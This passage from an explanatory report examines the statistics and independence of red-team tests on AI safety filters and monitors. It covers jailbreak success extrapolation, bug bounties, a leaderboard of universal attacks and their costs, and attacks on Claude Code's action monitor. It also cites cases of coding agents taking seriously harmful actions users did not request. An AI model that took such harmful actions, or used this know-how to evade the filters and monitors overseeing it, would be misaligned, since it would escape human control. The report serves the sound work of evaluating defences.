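Suppose attacks have succeeded on 60% of requests after 100 tries and *α* is 0.3. Ten times as many tries will multiply the share of requests without a successful attack by 10^−0.3, or about one half. The method therefore predicts success on 80% of requests after 1,000 tries and 90% after 10,000.

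A simpler method treats each request's observed success rate as its true rate. This fails for requests with no successes so far, because it implies they will never succeed. A request with a true success rate of one in 500 will usually fail on all of its first 100 tries, but has an 86% chance of succeeding at least once within 1,000.

Feng and colleagues tested both methods on 159 harmful requests, with three attacks, two language models and two graders. Using 100 tries per request, their method predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simpler method. In one case where the true rate was 92.6%, their method predicted 89.4% and the simpler one predicted 77.2%. Their method can also estimate how many tries an attacker needs to reach a given success rate. For a 95% success rate, it predicted 466, 382 and 197 tries in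 three examples where the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

A developer should be careful about using the method on a filter. The experiments tested language models, and mostly extrapolated by a factor of ten or less. The beta distribution gives every request some chance of success, so the predicted success rate approaches 100% as tries increase, even if the filter would block some requests forever. The method also predicts the grader's output, so false alarms that accumulate over many tries count as successes.

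The formula can't be fitted if no attack succeeded in the test. It also assumes that the thousandth attempt is no better designed than the first, so it describes an attacker who keeps trying without adapting to the filter.

### A campaign as one trial

An adaptive attacker's attempts depend on one another, so Kaur counts the whole campaign as a single trial. Suppose a tester sends the invented developer's filter 500 prompts over a week and the filter blocks them all. Treating these as 500 independent trials would give an upper bound of 0.6% on the rate at which prompts get through. But if the tester lacks the one idea that works, another 5,000 prompts would probably fail too, while a different tester might succeed in an afternoon. The developer needs to know how often testers with this budget succeed, but it has observed only one tester.

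The formulas for prompts also work for campaigns, provided the testers work separately and have the same budget. If ten campaigns all fail, the one-sided 95% upper bound on a campaign's chance of success is still 26%. Lowering the bound to 10% takes 29 campaigns without a success, or 580 hours of testing if the developer's security requirement sets a 20-hour budget for each. If the testers share ideas, their results are correlated, like those from ten wordings of one prompt, and the true bound is higher.

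As a positive control, the developer can give the testers a second filter with a known weakness, without saying which is which. If nine in ten testers beat the weak filter and none beats the new one, the new one is clearly better. If only two in ten can beat the weak filter, all ten would fail against an equally weak new filter 11% of the time.

An older version of the filter with a known bypass is a harder and more informative choice of weak system than the model with its filter switched off. Success against the unfiltered model shows that the testers can get harmful answers from it, but not that they can get around a filter.

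### Hours, queries and dollars

Developers and outside testers measure an attacker's effort in different units, and the results can be hard to compare.

Anthropic reported that 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype of its *Constitutional Classifiers* in a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. The company offered up to $15,000 for a universal bypass, a single method that would get answers to all ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one, but the prototype also refused many harmless requests. In February 2025 Anthropic opened a version with fewer false refusals to the public. This time 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours, and one found a universal bypass.

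If the 183 participants are separate trials, the first result puts an upper bound of 1.6% on the share of such people who would succeed. The second result, one in 339, is consistent with that. But if a filter stops 99.7% of attackers, there is about a 95% chance that at least one of 1,000 will get past it, and that person can publish the method.

Anthropic reported one serious vulnerability and no universal bypass in 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on the 2026 successor. The rate of serious failures per attempt looks better than in the public test, but the testers and the definition of failure were different. An hour of attacks by an expert is also a stronger test than an hour by a beginner. The AI Security Institute later bypassed classifiers that leading companies had deployed.

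Counting queries lets an evaluator give every system the same budget without estimating hours, but the result can depend on the budget chosen. Feng and colleagues compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, one that used a trained model and one that made random changes to the text. The trained attack did better with a single try per request. By 15 tries the random attack was ahead, and at 1,000 its success rate was 93%, compared with 75% for the trained attack. An evaluator should therefore report success at several budgets. The same number of queries can also take different amounts of effort, because an expert may think for a day before sending one.

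*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the Berkeley research non-profit FAR.AI, reports its results in dollars. The researchers combined 67 known techniques into 1,500 attacks, 1,000 of them at random and 500 put together by an experienced tester. They tested these on leading models with all their safeguards in place. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five fields, such as chemistry or cyberattacks.

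| Model | Universal attacks among 1,000 random | Universal attacks among 500 by expert | Average cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

The two weaker models serve as a positive control. The same attacks worked on them hundreds of times, so their failures against the other two models are informative.

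For a model with at least one universal attack, the average cost is the total spent on testing divided by the number of universal attacks found. Timm and colleagues also model a thrifty attacker who tries each candidate on eight requests, drops it if fewer than half succeed, and confirms the rest on about 100. The estimated cost is the price per query times the queries per candidate times the number of candidates the attacker must try. Successful attacks that share most of their techniques count for less than separate discoveries. Depending on the screening rule, the typical cost ranged from $120 to $925 for Grok and from $285 to $3,300 for Gemini, but Grok was cheaper under every rule.

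When the search finds nothing, the calculation uses the rule of three, which assumes that up to three successes could have been expected, and this gives the $14,200. The figure is the same for the biology safeguards of Grok and Gemini, where the search also found no universal attack, so it reflects the size of the search more than the strength of any particular model. A larger search with no successes would have produced a higher figure.

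Timm and colleagues overstate their result when they write that they are 95% confident an attacker would have to spend at least this much if a universal attack exists. The figure is an average for someone who searches the same collection of attacks in the same random order. An attacker who spends a tenth of that average still has about a 10% chance of success, and one with a better method might spend far less.

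The grader may also make some safeguards look stronger than they are. Compared with human labels, it missed 24% of successful attacks overall and 33% in biology. If those misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked on every biology request would score about 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. The team did find ten universal attacks on biology in the older Grok 4.3, so the grader does not always miss them, but finding none in the newer models is weaker evidence of strong safeguards than it appears.

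The leaderboard leaves out adaptive attacks because searching for a new attack against each model would have cost too much. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended systems, where static attacks stop working. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), therefore calls the results "a floor, not a clean bill of health". A safeguard that can be broken for $58 is weak, because anyone with the toolkit could repeat the attack, but a cost of more than $14,200 shows only that this method of attack is expensive.

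## Judging how independent the evaluator is

A developer can influence an outside test by choosing the evaluator, supplying prompts, grading the answers or deciding what to publish. FAR.AI and Trajectory Labs were both outside evaluators. FAR.AI chose which models to put on its leaderboard and published the results itself, but Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to attack Claude Code and announced the outcome.

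### Eight questions to ask

The table applies eight questions about evaluator independence to five real tests. The developer's own paper is Armstrong and colleagues' paper on DATDP, and the commissioned test is Trajectory Labs' work for Anthropic. The government case comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which describes attacks on successive versions of a monitor that reviews the actions of coding agents inside Anthropic. The other two are FAR.AI's leaderboard and Rehberger's attack on auto mode. A question mark means that the answer is unclear from the published accounts of the test.

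| Question | Developer's own paper | Commissioned test | Government institute | Outside leaderboard | Unpaid researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | The developer | The developer; fee not public | The public | ? | Nobody, as far as is known |
| Who chose the evaluator? | The developer | The developer | ? | FAR.AI chose itself | Rehberger chose himself |
| Who wrote the test items? | Outside teams, with alterations by the developer | Trajectory Labs | The institute | FAR.AI, from known techniques | Rehberger |
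| Could the developer see them first? | Yes | No | ? | The techniques, but not the combinations | No |
| Who grades? | The developer | ? | ? | FAR.AI | Rehberger |
| What access did the evaluator have? | Full | Released products | Versions of an internal monitor | Released models with their safeguards | Released product |
| Who can delay or edit publication? | The developer | Anthropic published; Trajectory Labs' rights: ? | ? | FAR.AI | Rehberger |
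| Could the result affect future work? | Yes, through sales | ? | Possibly, through access | ? | No contract known |

None of the five tests is independent in every row. The institute doesn't need a fee from Anthropic, but it can test an internal monitor only if Anthropic provides it. Rehberger didn't need Anthropic's permission, but he could only attack the released product.

Counting the favourable answers would be misleading, because one unfavourable answer can outweigh the others. Suppose 50 of 100 filters are leaky and let through one attack in 20, while the other 50 let through one in 1,000. Honest outsiders test each filter once with 50 new prompts. About 51 filters get a clean result, meaning that no attack gets through, and only about four of those are leaky. Now suppose each developer can commission up to ten such tests and publish only a clean one. All 50 of the better filters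 and about 28 leaky ones end up with a clean report. More than a third of the clean reports are for leaky filters, even though every evaluator was honest and every prompt was new.

The prospect of future work can influence an evaluator even if the fee for the current test doesn't depend on the result, because the developer can hire someone more lenient next time.

The invented developer could cheaply improve its test by asking a researcher elsewhere to write 50 new prompts, keep them private, grade the responses and publish the result whatever it is. This would change four of the eight answers, even if the developer chose and paid the researcher.

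### Apollo's two weeks with auto mode

Apollo Research's pilot with Anthropic handled access to the test items well. Apollo gave Anthropic some of the attacks it had inserted into recorded coding sessions, along with recommendations, then re-tested the hardened filter on others that Anthropic never saw. The attacks covered broad failures, data theft and safety-related threats.

The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across both sets of attacks, but Anthropic has not published a separate rate for the unseen ones. On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of the old one's misses and missed about 2% of the attacks the old one had caught. If the same changes had applied to all the attacks, the overall rate would have fallen to 0.5 × 12% + 0.02 × 88%, or 7.8%. The reported 7% may be lower because the filter did better on the attacks Anthropic had seen, or because "about half" is rounded.

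Neither company published the number of attacks, so readers cannot calculate a confidence interval. Seven misses in 100 attacks would give a 95% interval from 2.9% to 13.9%, while 70 in 1,000 would give 5.5% to 8.8%. Readers also need the number of attacks to judge whether the improvement could be due to chance. With the changes reported for the unseen set and a starting miss rate of 12%, McNemar's test would need about 170 independent attacks to reach significance at the 5% level. It would need more if some attacks were based on the same session or idea, because those are not independent.

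The only figures come from the developer, Anthropic. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), published more than three weeks before Anthropic's announcement, gives none. Besides the inserted attacks, it describes tests using fixed benchmarks and tests using dynamic attacks, but neither company published separate results for these.

Apollo also describes open questions that affect how to score a filter, including what counts as a user's permission and whether a filter should step in when an agent makes a risky change or only when the agent runs or publishes it. If the filter allows the change but blocks the publication, one grader could count a miss and another a success. Neither company explains which rules the graders used or who applied them.

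Apollo has commercial interests that could bias its evaluation in opposite directions. It wants to run regular campaigns for AI developers, beginning with the leading laboratories, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic. It also offers Watcher, a product that oversees AI agents, which customers may want more if they distrust the built-in filter. Nothing in either account suggests that these interests changed the result. Neither account mentions who paid for the pilot.

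The AI Security Institute's work on Anthropic's internal monitor had a similar structure. The institute found vulnerabilities in every version it tested, and its best attacks later informed Anthropic's tests of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. Its summary gives no success rates, so readers can't tell from it whether later versions were harder to beat.

### A safety index with industry partners

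An evaluator also has to choose which harms to test, and companies with a stake in the result can help make that choice. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) presents a Safety Index that scores language models on refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones of the same type. The index combines four public tests with one that Artificial Analysis developed. Its first version covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns and that industry partners identified as their greatest concerns.

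Artificial Analysis developed the accompanying list of risks with NVIDIA and Microsoft, and 24 other organisations supported the work. These partners include language model developers, such as AI21 and NAVER, and security vendors, such as CrowdStrike and HiddenLayer. Scale AI, another partner, created the benchmark behind one of the five tests. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark's 500 expert-written adversarial prompts, which have their own grading rubrics.

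The partners' involvement doesn't show that the scores favour them. Few people would object to a test of whether models help with weapons of mass destruction, whoever proposed it. The topics missing from the index matter more. Artificial Analysis left out bias, manipulation and data privacy because the right response often depends on judgement or context. Starting without them is reasonable, but a model could score well on the index and still handle private data badly.

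The testing conditions also affect the ranking. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, but runs models with downloadable weights locally, without safety filters. A gap between the two kinds of model may therefore come from the filters rather than the models' training. This comparison is fair for someone worried about a motivated attacker, who can run a downloaded model without a filter, but it is less useful to a company that plans to run the same model behind a filter.

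### Sponsorship in medicine

Medicine offers much better evidence on whether a sponsor affects results, because trials usually declare their funding and researchers have compared thousands of them. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies funded in other ways. Two people screened the papers, extracted the data and assessed the risk of bias.

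They reported risk ratios, which divide how often something happened in sponsored studies by how often it happened in the others.

| Finding | Papers | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product worked | 25 | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 29 | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) |
| Favourable results on harms | 4 | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) |
| Conclusions that agreed with the results | 6 | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) |
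| Low risk of bias from blinding | 13 | 1.25 (1.05 to 1.50) |

If 50 of 100 independently funded studies favoured a product, a risk ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 of 100 sponsored studies did. Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for this ratio, low for conclusions and very low for harms.

The sponsored studies were similar to the others in how they assigned patients to treatments, followed them up and selected outcomes to report, and they were better at blinding. Lundh and colleagues therefore concluded that standard checks for bias could not explain the difference. A safety report could likewise have a correct confidence interval, a validated grader and a frozen filter, and still favour its sponsor in ways that a methods checklist would miss.

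Sismondo (2021), in *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, explains that drug companies usually control a sponsored trial from its design to the draft of the article. They can choose a weak comparison treatment, a favourable dose, or patients likely to respond, and they can publish successful trials more often than failed ones. About 70% to 75% of the industry's spending on trials goes to contract research companies rather than to independent researchers, so hiring an outside organisation does not in itself remove the sponsor's control. The developer of a safety filter can similarly choose the baseline, the prompts and the definition of a bypass.

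The comparisons are observational, so they do not establish Sismondo's claim that industry funding must be biasing the results. Sismondo argues that other funders have no consistent reason to favour one side, but companies may prefer to pay for trials of products they already expect to succeed. Comparing trials within one class of drugs reduces this problem but may not remove it. The lower agreement between results and conclusions is harder to explain this way, because a better product would not justify conclusions that go beyond the data.

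A newer study, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, compares degrees of industry involvement across 409 industry-sponsored trials. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials with only industry funding and 80% of those with mixed funding. Favourable results were therefore only 1.15 times as common with industry funding alone, a smaller difference than the odds ratio of 2.9 suggests. The sample consists of highly cited trials, which may be more likely to report successes.

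These medical figures are a good reason to examine who controlled a test of an AI safety filter, but they do not give a correction factor for its reported block rate. A filter's developer can change the product within days of a bad result and test it again, which is much harder with a drug.

### Bias, a different question or a different level of skill

The four published results for Claude Code's action filter illustrate why comparing insiders with outsiders can mislead. The filter missed 17% of real dangerous actions in Anthropic's own test. The pilot with Apollo ended with a 7% miss rate, the test Anthropic commissioned found no successful attacks, and Rehberger's attack usually worked. Anthropic's own result was therefore worse than the result of the test it commissioned.

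The four tests differed too much for their results to prove that Anthropic was unusually strict with itself or that Trajectory Labs was lenient. One test used mistakes that agents had made without an attacker, one used attacks inserted into recorded sessions, one used attacks prepared against an older model, and one used a single attack built for the product. The versions of the filter probably differed too. Kaur points out that such differences can change a measured rate even if the system stays the same.

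Separating these explanations takes a test designed for the purpose. Suppose the invented developer's staff and an outside team each write 500 attacks on the same frozen filter. Each team then grades all 1,000 results without knowing who wrote which attack. The bypass rates might look like this:

| | Graded by staff | Graded by outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Staff's attacks | 2% | 4% |
| Outsiders' attacks | 10% | 12% |

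If each team had published only its own work, readers would have seen 2% from the developer and 12% from the outsiders. The full table shows that the difference in graders accounts for two percentage points of the gap and the difference in attacks for eight. It doesn't show which grader is right, so a third reader still needs to check some of the disputed answers.

The eight-point gap could come from the outsiders' greater skill or from the staff's reluctance to break their own product. To find out, both teams could attack another company's filter. If the staff did as well as the outsiders there, a general lack of skill probably wouldn't explain their poor results on their own filter. They might have held back, or missed the same attacks in testing that they had missed when building the filter.

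### The case for developer testing

Developers can run tests that outsiders cannot. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to share their data. A model rated the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

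An outside team could not have made this comparison without access to users' private work. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in experience or in the tasks they gave the agent. Anthropic did not publish the number of sessions. The percentages apply only to flagged sessions, so they do not estimate how often serious harm happens in ordinary use.

Private data, knowledge of a filter's weak points and the danger of leaking prompts are good reasons to involve the developer, but none of them requires the developer to grade the results or control publication. Outsiders can also protect dangerous material. For example, FAR.AI reports in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that it withheld some attacks. An evaluator that needs private data can work on the developer's premises or send its test code to the developer to run.

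According to Anthropic, a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, is receiving access similar to an employee's. Such a team can inspect things that Rehberger could not, but it also depends more on the company, which could withdraw the access. A written agreement that guarantees both access for a fixed period and the right to publish would reduce this dependence.

### Weak and self-interested outsiders

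An outsider may be independent of the developer and still run a poor test. Rehberger's samples of five runs were enough to show that his attack worked, but too small to estimate its success rate precisely.

An evaluator's lack of skill is harder to spot, because it makes a filter look good. A failed attack is weak evidence that a filter works if the team would rarely have broken a bad one. A developer that wanted a favorable report could therefore hire a weak team, give it complete freedom and publish everything it found.

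Outside evaluators can also benefit from finding failures, because a striking bypass gets attention and a month of finding nothing may leave them with nothing to publish. In its announcement, FAR.AI called its findings "very alarming" and promoted its own minimum standard for safeguards. It also tests models for developers, so publicity could bring it more work. But it published its method, the number of attacks and the main limits of its results, so readers can judge the evidence separately from the tone.

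### Rules and proposals for outside evaluation

The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind support outside testing of advanced models before release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Lawmakers still have to decide who should approve, choose and pay the evaluators.

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, includes a safety chapter for developers of the most advanced models. Developers who sign it agree to have qualified independent evaluators test for serious risks. They are exempt if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and found no qualified evaluator. The second exemption is understandable in a young field, but it also covers the cases where an outside check may be hardest to replace.

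The code also protects outside researchers who test models after release. Signatories agree to give some evaluators free access, and not to train on their test material without permission. They agree not to retaliate against researchers who follow rules on safety, privacy and disclosure. A developer can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days after learning of a finding. These commitments directly address three of the eight questions, those on access, use of the test items and control over publication.

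American states have moved more cautiously. In 2025 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described a version of SB 53, the state's AI safety bill, that required yearly outside audits but delayed them until 2030 to give the new auditing industry time to grow. According to a later committee analysis, legislators dropped the audits to address opposition but kept protections for employees who report certain risks. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* describes a stricter proposal, under which developers would hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most demanding state proposals up to June 2026 gained little support, while more modest ones that matched industry practice became law.

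The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create two kinds of outside check. Large developers would hire an auditor every year to check whether they had followed their own safety framework. The developer and the auditor could not have a financial interest in each other, although the developer could pay for the audit. If a developer had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, organisations licensed by the Commerce Department would also assess whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risks to an acceptable level.

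To get a licence, an evaluator would have to disclose its funding and show that it is independent of the AI industry. Depending on the regulations, that could be difficult for a firm whose main customers are AI laboratories. An evaluator could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This would give evaluators a financial reason to be strict, which could offset their wish to please clients. It could also encourage them to report every minor weakness to protect themselves.

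Anthropic's proposals have varied. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls on governments and industry to set standards for evaluators and ensure they have funding and access. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes two further safeguards in the company's June 2026 framework. Evaluators would have no financial ties to the developer, and a rating and assignment system would stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator.

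The draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, published by Politico in October 2026, was weaker on these points. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Developers could pay evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes TechCrunch's doubt that this would keep payments from influencing evaluations. The doubt is reasonable, because the hope of being hired again could still influence an evaluator whose current fee did not depend on the result.

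Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock at the research group LawAI, who expects auditors to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, writes that the evaluator a laboratory picks might be the government's only source of information from inside that laboratory.

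Anthropic replied that the draft was a starting point for discussion and did not include everything it wanted in law. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, wrote that the company would clarify that states should keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the company called its wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Stronger state standards could answer part of the criticism, but evaluators could still depend for their income on the companies they assess.

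Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The path for federal frontier AI governance* proposes that the government supply the evaluators at first, because an independent private market does not yet exist. Private firms could take over gradually, with government approval. Publicly funded evaluators would not need to win a developer's next contract. But they would also need a legal right of access, or a developer could still decide which filters they could test.

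## Repeating the test independently

An outside researcher who wants to check the invented developer's result, 50 prompts blocked out of 50, can repeat the test in three ways.

| Repetition | What the researcher changes | What a different result could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun | Nothing | Errors in the log, code or grading, and randomness in the system |
| Fresh batch | The prompts, drawn again by the same recipe | Luck in the first draw, or prompts and filter versions chosen because they passed |
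| New attack | The method of attack | A weakness that the original recipe could not reach |

If the filter blocks the same 50 prompts again, the developer's log is probably accurate, but the repeat reveals little about other prompts. Testing a fresh batch written by the same method shows whether the result holds for new prompts of that kind. If a new attack gets through, the original result may still be correct for prompts written by the original method, but the developer can't extend it to attackers who use different methods.

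*LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) cites examples from tests of school mathematics. Two models made the same number of errors on a popular test, but after researchers cleaned up its faulty questions, one made eight times as many errors as the other. Another team wrote new problems to mirror the old ones, and some models' accuracy fell by up to 13%, a drop that rerunning the old problems could not have revealed.

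### What reruns have found

In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) repeated 30 published attacks on language models. They had AI agents read each paper and write code for the attack, with the original code as a guide for 22 of the 30. They then matched each paper's target model, requests and settings, and its grader where feasible.

The repeated success rates were on average 0.26 percentage points above the published ones. This average is close to zero partly because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. Ignoring direction, the average gap was 5.7 points, and individual results ranged from 16 points below the published rate to 20 above it. Some of this variation is due to chance, since two separate samples of 100 requests, each with a true success rate of 80%, would differ by about 4.5 points on average.

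A one-sided rule also raises the average. If an attack fell more than ten points short of its published rate, the team tried to repair the code and kept the new version if it scored at least as well. The team did not recheck attacks that exceeded their published rate by ten points.

Even an exact rerun can produce different output. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) asked two Claude models 20 harmless questions ten times each, with temperature, which controls randomness, set to zero. The answers matched exactly 98.5% of the time for one model and 58.5% for the other. A filter that uses a hosted model could change its verdicts in the same way.

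### Ten successes in a row

The main experiment in *The Great Pretender* measured how much randomness affects attack success rates. Monteuuis and his co-authors, who work at the chip company Qualcomm, ran four automated attacks on five open models, using part of JailbreakBench. Two versions of the classifier Llama Guard served as graders. The researchers compared the usual rule, which counts one harmful verdict as a success, with a stricter rule that requires ten in a row.

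The stricter rule lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations of attack, model and grader. One attack's success rate fell from 96% to 80%. The ranking of the attacks did not change. With the grader's temperature at zero, the drop disappeared, so the grader's randomness caused it. Raising that temperature from zero to one cut another attack's rate of ten successes in a row from 86% to 32%.

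Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that published success rates are systematically inflated. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because it compares two ways of scoring their own runs rather than comparing published rates with rates from repeated tests. Requiring a grader to flag a response ten times in a row is also much stricter than requiring it once. If a grader flags a response 90% of the time, it will flag that response in ten consecutive checks only 35% of the time. A single verdict is still an unbiased estimate of how often the grader flags responses, and a real attacker needs only one success.

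The paper opens with an attack that had a published success rate of 80% but worked in five of ten attempts when repeated. However, the published rate came from a closed model and the repeat used an open one. The 95% confidence interval for five in ten also runs from 19% to 81%, which includes 80%.

The size of the main experiment is unclear. The text refers to a set of ten prompts, while the appendix gives 1,000, each run from five random starting points. Ten seems more likely, because the individual rates quoted above are all multiples of 2%, as they would be if ten prompts were each run five times. An observed rate of 50% would then have a 95% interval from 37% to 63%, instead of the 49% to 51% expected with 1,000 prompts.

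When the researchers kept only attack prompts that had succeeded ten times in a row, instead of once, the success rate in later strict tests rose by 12 to 30 points. Some prompts that succeed once do so by luck and do worse when retested. A filter version that a developer keeps because of one clean run may also do worse when retested.

### What a replicator needs

Small undocumented choices can greatly change a result. Beyer and colleagues found that leaving out a model's standard opening instructions cut one attack's success rate from 77% to 47%. They also note that papers often test on a subset of a benchmark, sometimes as few as 40 prompts, without properly documenting which prompts they used or why.

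The invented developer should therefore give the replicator:

| Item | What to provide |
|---|---|
| Filter | Version, threshold, instructions, any hosted model it calls, and the test dates |
| Main model | Version, standing instructions and temperature |
| Prompts | The 50 prompts, or the recipe with its lists of requests and disguises |
| Attempts | Tries per prompt, and the rules for retrying and stopping |
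| Grader | Version, instructions, temperature and the saved responses |
| Counts | Exact numbers of bypasses and trials, and which prompts share an idea |
| Exclusions | Every prompt, run and filter version left out, with the reason |
| Access | The same service that the developer tested, with permission to attack it |

The saved responses matter because two graders can be compared fairly only on the same responses. Nguyen and colleagues make this point and acknowledge that their own study's records don't fully specify which responses each grader received. A replicator who changes the grader should say so, as Armstrong and colleagues did when they re-created an earlier attack dataset.

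Kaur offers a 22-field template for reporting tests that find no harmful outputs. It is meant to help readers weigh such a result, so it has no fields for the filter's version, the grader or exclusions. A developer could complete all 22 fields and still not give others enough information to repeat the test. The table above adds the missing fields.

The most important field in Kaur's template is the trial unit, because every other number depends on whether a trial is a prompt, a response or a whole campaign. The exact counts of harmful outcomes and trials, both in that unit, are the next most important. A replicator can calculate an interval from "0 of 50 prompts", but not from "no significant failures".

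The template also requires the number of responses per prompt and the correlation between those responses, which are used to calculate the effective sample size. The calculation is correct only if the sample size entered is the number of responses, not prompts. For example, 50 unrelated prompts with ten perfectly correlated responses each give 500 responses and an effective sample size of 50. Entering 50 as the sample size would incorrectly give five.

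The key fields for an adaptive attack are the same procedure's success rates against a system known to be weak and against an acceptable one.

### Four bypasses in the second 50

Suppose the researcher draws 50 new prompts using the developer's method and runs them on the same version of the filter, and four get through. The researcher's result of 92% blocked seems to contradict the developer's announced "100% blocked".

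Fisher's exact test checks whether chance could explain the difference. Across the two tests, four of 100 prompts got through. If both batches were equally hard, the probability that all four would fall in the researcher's batch is

(50 × 49 × 48 × 47) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97) = 0.059

The opposite split, with all four in the developer's batch, is just as likely, so the two-sided *p*-value is about 0.12. By the usual 5% standard, the results do not clearly conflict. Five bypasses would not have met that standard either (*p* = 0.056), but six would have (*p* = 0.027).

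Since the recipe, filter and grader were the same, the researcher can pool the results. The pooled bypass rate is 4%, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 10%. Tests this small would miss most differences, so the *p*-value doesn't prove that the two batches were equally hard. If the researcher wrote better disguises than the recipe called for, the pooled rate doesn't describe either batch.

A larger replication would measure the filter's bypass rate precisely without showing that the developer's result was wrong. Suppose the true rate is 5%. A test of 50 prompts would then find no bypasses 7.7% of the time. The researcher could test 5,000 prompts and find 250 bypasses, and the developer's clean run would still be good luck. The replication would show that the original test was uninformative, but the upper bound of about 6% in the rewritten announcement would be correct.

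Luck can also make two careful teams appear to disagree. If a filter lets through one attack in 100 and each team tests it with 50 attacks, there is a 48% chance that exactly one team will report "100% blocked".

### Sizing a replication and judging agreement

Researchers often choose a replication's sample size to give 80% or 90% power to detect the effect that the original study estimated. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) advises caution with this method because it treats the original estimate as exact. The paper recommends the largest feasible sample or, when the evidence informs a particular decision, a sample that balances precision against cost. The usual method fails for the invented developer because, with an estimate of 0%, there is no effect to detect.

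The replicator should instead choose a sample size based on the claim being tested. This requires two numbers, the lowest unacceptable bypass rate and the rate a good filter should achieve. Suppose these are 5% and 1%. If the test uses 153 fresh prompts and allows up to three bypasses, a filter with a 5% bypass rate passes less than 5% of the time, and one with a 1% bypass rate passes 93% of the time.

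*A glass half full interpretation of the replicability of psychological science* (Leek and Patil, 2015) uses a prediction interval to judge whether two results agree. This is the range in which the replication's result should fall, allowing for sampling error in both studies. In a set of repeated psychology experiments, 77% of the new results fell within the 95% interval.

Agreement in this sense is easy to achieve when the original test is small. After the developer's 0 of 50, the 95% prediction interval for another 50 prompts runs from zero to five bypasses, so a replicator who measured a bypass rate of 10% would "agree" with a developer who measured 0%. *Replication studies considered harmful* (2018) describes the same problem in software engineering, where one experiment was so imprecise that a replication finding anything from a large negative effect to a small-to-medium positive one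 would have confirmed it.

A better rule is to compare the replication's own interval with the limit in the claim. The claim is wrong for that recipe if the whole interval is above the limit, and the replication supports it if the whole interval is below. If the interval includes the limit, more prompts are needed to settle the question. The researcher's four bypasses in 50 prompts give a 95% interval from 2.2% to 19.2%. This refutes a claim that the bypass rate is below 1%, even though the result is statistically compatible with the developer's clean run. It leaves open whether the rate is below 5%.

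Results from a new attack estimate a different rate, so they should never be pooled with results from the original attack. For adaptive campaigns, Kaur counts a repetition as independent only if it starts from the beginning, with a different operator or random seed and no shared state. A tester who has read the first team's notes is continuing that team's campaign.

### Filters that change without notice

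Someone repeating a test may unknowingly test a different filter. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine developers that sell online access to their models. All nine give their models version names, and seven publish numerical safety results. None gives outsiders a way to confirm that the system answering their requests is the one described in the safety report. Only two flag safety-relevant changes in their release notes.

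A model's name may also not identify its filter. Microsoft's Azure service filters content by default when running OpenAI's models, while OpenAI's own API does not apply the same filtering. Repeating a test of the same model on a different service could therefore produce a different result.

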